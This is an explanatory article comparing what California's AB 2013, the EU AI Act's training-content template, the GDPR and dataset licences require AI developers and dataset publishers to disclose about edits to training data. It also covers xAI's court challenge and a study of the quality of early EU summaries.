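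According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), "developer" includes individuals as well as organisations, and the law has no exemption for small companies or openly released models. Retraining counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The only exemptions are for systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft, and for military or national security systems available only to federal bodies. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that the law covers data used for testing, so it applies to a test set with altered labels.

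The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least these points:

1. Their sources or owners
2. How they further the system's intended purpose
3. The number of data points, which can be a general range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
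8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information (statistics about groups of consumers)
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used them
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

Item 9, the only one about edits, covers whether the developer modified the data and why. Nearly every developer cleans its data, so the answer to the first part is almost always yes. In an invented example, a developer could write, "We removed duplicates and low-quality text to improve the model." That would address both parts without identifying a dataset, a method or an amount. According to PYMNTS, the statute doesn't define how much detail a high-level summary needs.

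An earlier, stricter draft called for "a description of any cleaning, processing, or modification to the dataset", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The enacted law requires developers to disclose only whether there was any, and its purpose. The law also refers to "the datasets" where the draft had "the dataset", which makes it easier for a developer to give one answer for everything it used.

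Item 9 also covers only modifications "by the developer". If someone deletes every article about a strike from a public news corpus and uploads the result, a company that then trains a model on that copy can truthfully answer that it made no changes.

### What companies have published under AB 2013

OpenAI and Anthropic both posted disclosures when the law took effect. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on all twelve items, and Anthropic's as a numbered document with more explanation. Neither company names a specific dataset. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also lists only broad groups.

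Without the names of the datasets, even a careful answer to item 9 has limited value. If a company says it filtered its web data for safety, an outsider can't get the original to see what is missing, or tell whether the company started from a corpus that someone else had already filtered.

Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's document appears to have been written entirely by a chatbot. Johnston relies partly on the document's style, which is weak evidence, and a machine-written disclosure could still be accurate. It matters more whether someone who knows the data checked the disclosure.

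Developers risk little by making vague disclosures. Sokhansanj points out that AB 2013 has no enforcement provision, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law. As of January 2026, California's attorney general had issued no guidance on AB 2013 and had not begun to enforce it. Popular AI reports that the state's justice department requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosures. Goodwin expects other developers to base their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so brief answers could become standard before any court decides whether they are enough.

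### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and posted its own limited disclosure the next day. It then sought a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

xAI's first argument concerns trade secrets. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and courts have accepted that a trade secret can be property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Forcing xAI to publish them would destroy that value. Sokhansanj thinks the law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI, because a company that built a model before the law existed had more reason to expect confidentiality. But OpenAI and Anthropic complied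 without apparent difficulty, which suggests that a developer can satisfy the law and keep its secrets.

xAI's second argument is that the law compels it to speak. US courts usually apply a strict test to laws that dictate what someone must say, but a more lenient one when the law requires factual statements that help customers choose a product. xAI wants the stricter test, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling purpose and is closely fitted to it. The company also claims that the state is trying to influence the output of AI models by targeting the data behind them. Its third argument is that the law is too vague to follow.

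Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that xAI's trade secret argument described the AI industry in general instead of the company's own practices. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. A filtering method is a more plausible trade secret than the name of a public dataset, so a better-argued case might weaken item 9 more than item 1. But item 9 covers only whether the developer modified the data and for what purpose, so a developer can comply without revealing its method.

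Bernal concluded that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI model to use or rely on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the reasoning. The judge gives the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. That consumer would have as much reason to ask whether the developer had filtered medical data out. xAI's evidence that California wanted to eliminate biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or a legislator.

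Bernal then applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't demand more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win under this test, since later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. On the vagueness claim, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

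xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California told the court in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also supported the state. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should go easier on laws that increase the flow of accurate information about products. xAI replied that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

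The court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The statute's twelve items are a minimum, and it sets no upper limit. The court had published no decision by November 28, and developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for either side would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

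The Ninth Circuit might also treat some of the items differently from others. In a dispute over California's climate disclosure rules, it let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. But it temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

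### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to publish a summary of the content used to train the model, even if it is open-source. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025).

The form has three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model, and gives the amount of each type of data in broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The second lists data sources, including public datasets, private datasets, pages the provider scraped itself, user data and synthetic data. The third covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

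The provider must name and link to each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. The provider measures each dataset after filtering, so heavy filtering can remove a dataset from the named list. Suppose a provider trains on 10 trillion tokens of filtered public text, including one corpus that it cut from 500 billion tokens to 250 billion. That corpus is 2.5% of the total, so the provider can leave out its name and cover it in a general description of the smaller datasets.

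A provider that edits a public dataset usually doesn't have to say so. Under the template's instructions, a filtered or preprocessed copy doesn't count as a new dataset and doesn't need its own entry. If the provider used only part of a large dataset, it must indicate its "general approach to selecting those parts". That would cover a filter that dropped a tenth of the documents, but the provider doesn't have to state the fraction dropped or list what was removed.

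The rules for rewritten text are less clear. Providers must disclose synthetic data and identify the models that generated it, but this requirement excludes AI used "to clean or enrich data". A company that had a language model rewrite a billion web pages could call the work cleaning and not disclose it. But the rewritten pages are also the direct output of another model, which is how the template describes synthetic data. Treating them as synthetic data is the better reading for a full rewrite, because little of the original wording is left, but the notice doesn't settle the question.

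In the part on illegal content, providers describe in general terms how they avoid or remove it, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The Commission is most concerned about child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted works. Providers don't have to reveal trade secrets, and they can leave out filtering for other purposes, such as making the model more capable. A filter that removes science fiction about dangerous AI would not belong in this part, since the stories are legal.

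EU copyright law lets developers mine published text and data unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. Providers must describe how they respected these opt-outs, including any measures taken by the third parties that supplied their datasets. They don't have to list the owners who opted out or count the works they removed.

Providers must also list the main websites that they or their contractors scraped directly. The list covers the top 10% of domains by amount of content, or fewer for small companies. Common Crawl snapshots count as a public dataset, so the list may omit a newspaper's site if its articles reached the model that way. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer individual requests about unlisted sites.

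Providers that train a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially. Edits to a listed dataset don't trigger an update. If a publisher deletes half of a corpus after a model has trained on it, the unchanged summary may then link to the shortened corpus. The template has a field for the version of the summary, with links to earlier versions, but no field for the version of a dataset.

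This table compares what the two laws specifically require a developer to disclose about edits:

| | AB 2013 | EU template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the developer edited the data | Yes | Only selection from large public datasets, opt-outs and removal of illegal content |
| Purpose of the edit | Yes | No |
| Method | No | In general terms, for the same three kinds of edit |
| Amount removed or rewritten | No | No |
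| Version of the source dataset | No | No |
| Earlier edits by other people | No | Only how suppliers respected opt-outs |

The duty to publish began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to publish, and may explain any gaps they can't reasonably fill. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data.

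### How good the first summaries were

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, and a Microsoft document with a similar structure that Microsoft had not labelled as an EU summary.

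The five documents were scored on up to 242 points, with more weight given to important points. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
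| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft's low score is understandable. In the part of the form on the use of public data, the company wrote, "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bielik lost points partly because its list of public datasets referred readers to other documents for the details.

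The differences among the other four are less reliable. Blankvoort and colleagues describe each overall score as the average of the section scores, but the published section scores don't average to those totals. For usefulness, a simple average gives SmolLM3 about 70% and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their order. The researchers may have used a different weighting from the one they describe. One researcher did all the scoring and another checked it, so there were no independent ratings to compare.

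A provider can get a high score without documenting its edits. Apertus scored 100% on data processing, but that section of the form covers only opt-outs and illegal content. Bria reports using only licensed data, for which the form requires very little. The study is better evidence that small providers can complete the form than that the completed forms disclose enough. It also counted missing summaries before enforcement began, so some of the six large companies may have published theirs since.

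### Contents without reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that longer lists of contents would not fix these laws. Such lists don't explain why the developer included each item or how anyone could object. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions, then write them up as a tidy sequence, so readers don't see where somebody could have chosen differently. For example, Orr notes that outsiders don't know how the large companies' web crawlers decide which pages to collect first, although research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked sites in English.

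The criticism also applies to edits. Item 9 covers purpose, but a developer can answer "to improve quality" without explaining why its filter treated dialect or court reports as poor quality. The EU template doesn't require developers to state a purpose.

The Commission says the summary can be brief because the AI Act calls for it to be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". It wants the public to be able to understand the summary and small companies to be able to produce it. It also wants to protect how providers select and prepare data, which can be a competitive advantage. The template therefore requires more detail about public datasets than about licensed ones, whose owners already know about the deal.

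These reasons justify keeping a filter's code and thresholds out of a public summary. They are less convincing as reasons to leave out why an edit was made, which might take one sentence to explain. A company could disclose that it removed most virology papers to limit help with biological weapons without telling competitors much about how it found the papers. Lawmakers could also require companies to give the technical details to a regulator in confidence. Sokhansanj notes that some AI laws rely on disclosures to regulators, and that another California law, SB 53, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Confidential reports would help regulators but not researchers who want to reuse the data.

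### Erasing personal data and telling those who have copies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring notice of a change. It applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, and binds anyone who decides why and how to use such data, including a dataset's publisher.

Under Article 17, a person can have their data erased if, for example, the publisher used it unlawfully, no longer needs it, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. This right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and some public interests. A publisher can also refuse if erasure would probably make research impossible or seriously impair it. That would be hard to argue for one person's posts in a corpus of a billion web pages, but easier for one patient in a study of 40 people with a rare disease.

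Article 19 then requires the publisher to tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The same duty applies when the publisher corrects personal data at the person's request. If the person asks, the publisher must also tell them who the recipients are.

This works well when the publisher knows who has the data. A hospital that sent a file to six universities, for example, can write to all six. But publishers of open datasets that people download anonymously, such as Common Crawl's, don't know whom to notify. The exception therefore favours publishers who keep no records of downloads. Requiring downloaders to register would solve this, but it would also mean collecting more personal data, which the GDPR discourages.

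If the publisher has made the data public, Article 17 also requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who are using the data that the person wants links and copies erased. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a telephone directory and decided that a regulator could order its publisher to inform search engines. For an open dataset, reasonable steps could include a dated notice on the download page and messages to known mirrors and makers of derivatives, though the regulation doesn't specify these measures. A public notice should leave out the person's name to avoid drawing attention to what they wanted erased.

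A notice under Article 19 of the GDPR doesn't delete the copies other people hold. A company in Europe that receives one has its own duties under that law and must decide whether to erase the data. The GDPR exempts anyone who keeps the dataset for purely private use, and it may not apply to a company elsewhere with no European business. Many edits also fall outside Article 19. For example, it doesn't require a publisher to tell anyone that it removed a newspaper's articles over copyright or filtered out weapons research on its own initiative.

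### People who republish an edited corpus

AB 2013 and the EU template apply to those who build AI models or systems. Neither covers someone who only edits a corpus and uploads it. Hugging Face, for example, published an EU summary for its SmolLM3 model, but neither would require it to disclose a change to FineWeb, the web corpus it also maintains. The GDPR can apply to the uploader, but it covers only the personal data in the corpus.

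The most direct duty to announce an edit often comes from the dataset's licence. Under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, anyone who shares a modified version must indicate that they modified it and keep any record of earlier modifications. They can label it "modified" without describing what changed.

The Open Database License requires anyone who publicly uses an altered database to offer either the whole altered version or a file of the alterations, which can instead describe the method used to make them. An uploader who publishes the whole edited corpus meets this requirement without listing the changes, so users have to find the changes themselves. FineWeb uses the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which requires credit to the source but no statement of changes.

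To enforce a licence, the original publisher also has to find the edited copy, notice the changes and decide that a complaint is worth the trouble. Some datasets have no licence conditions to enforce. US federal data is generally free of copyright within the United States, so anyone there could rename a column in the veterans' table, keep the old title and upload the result without breaking a licence.
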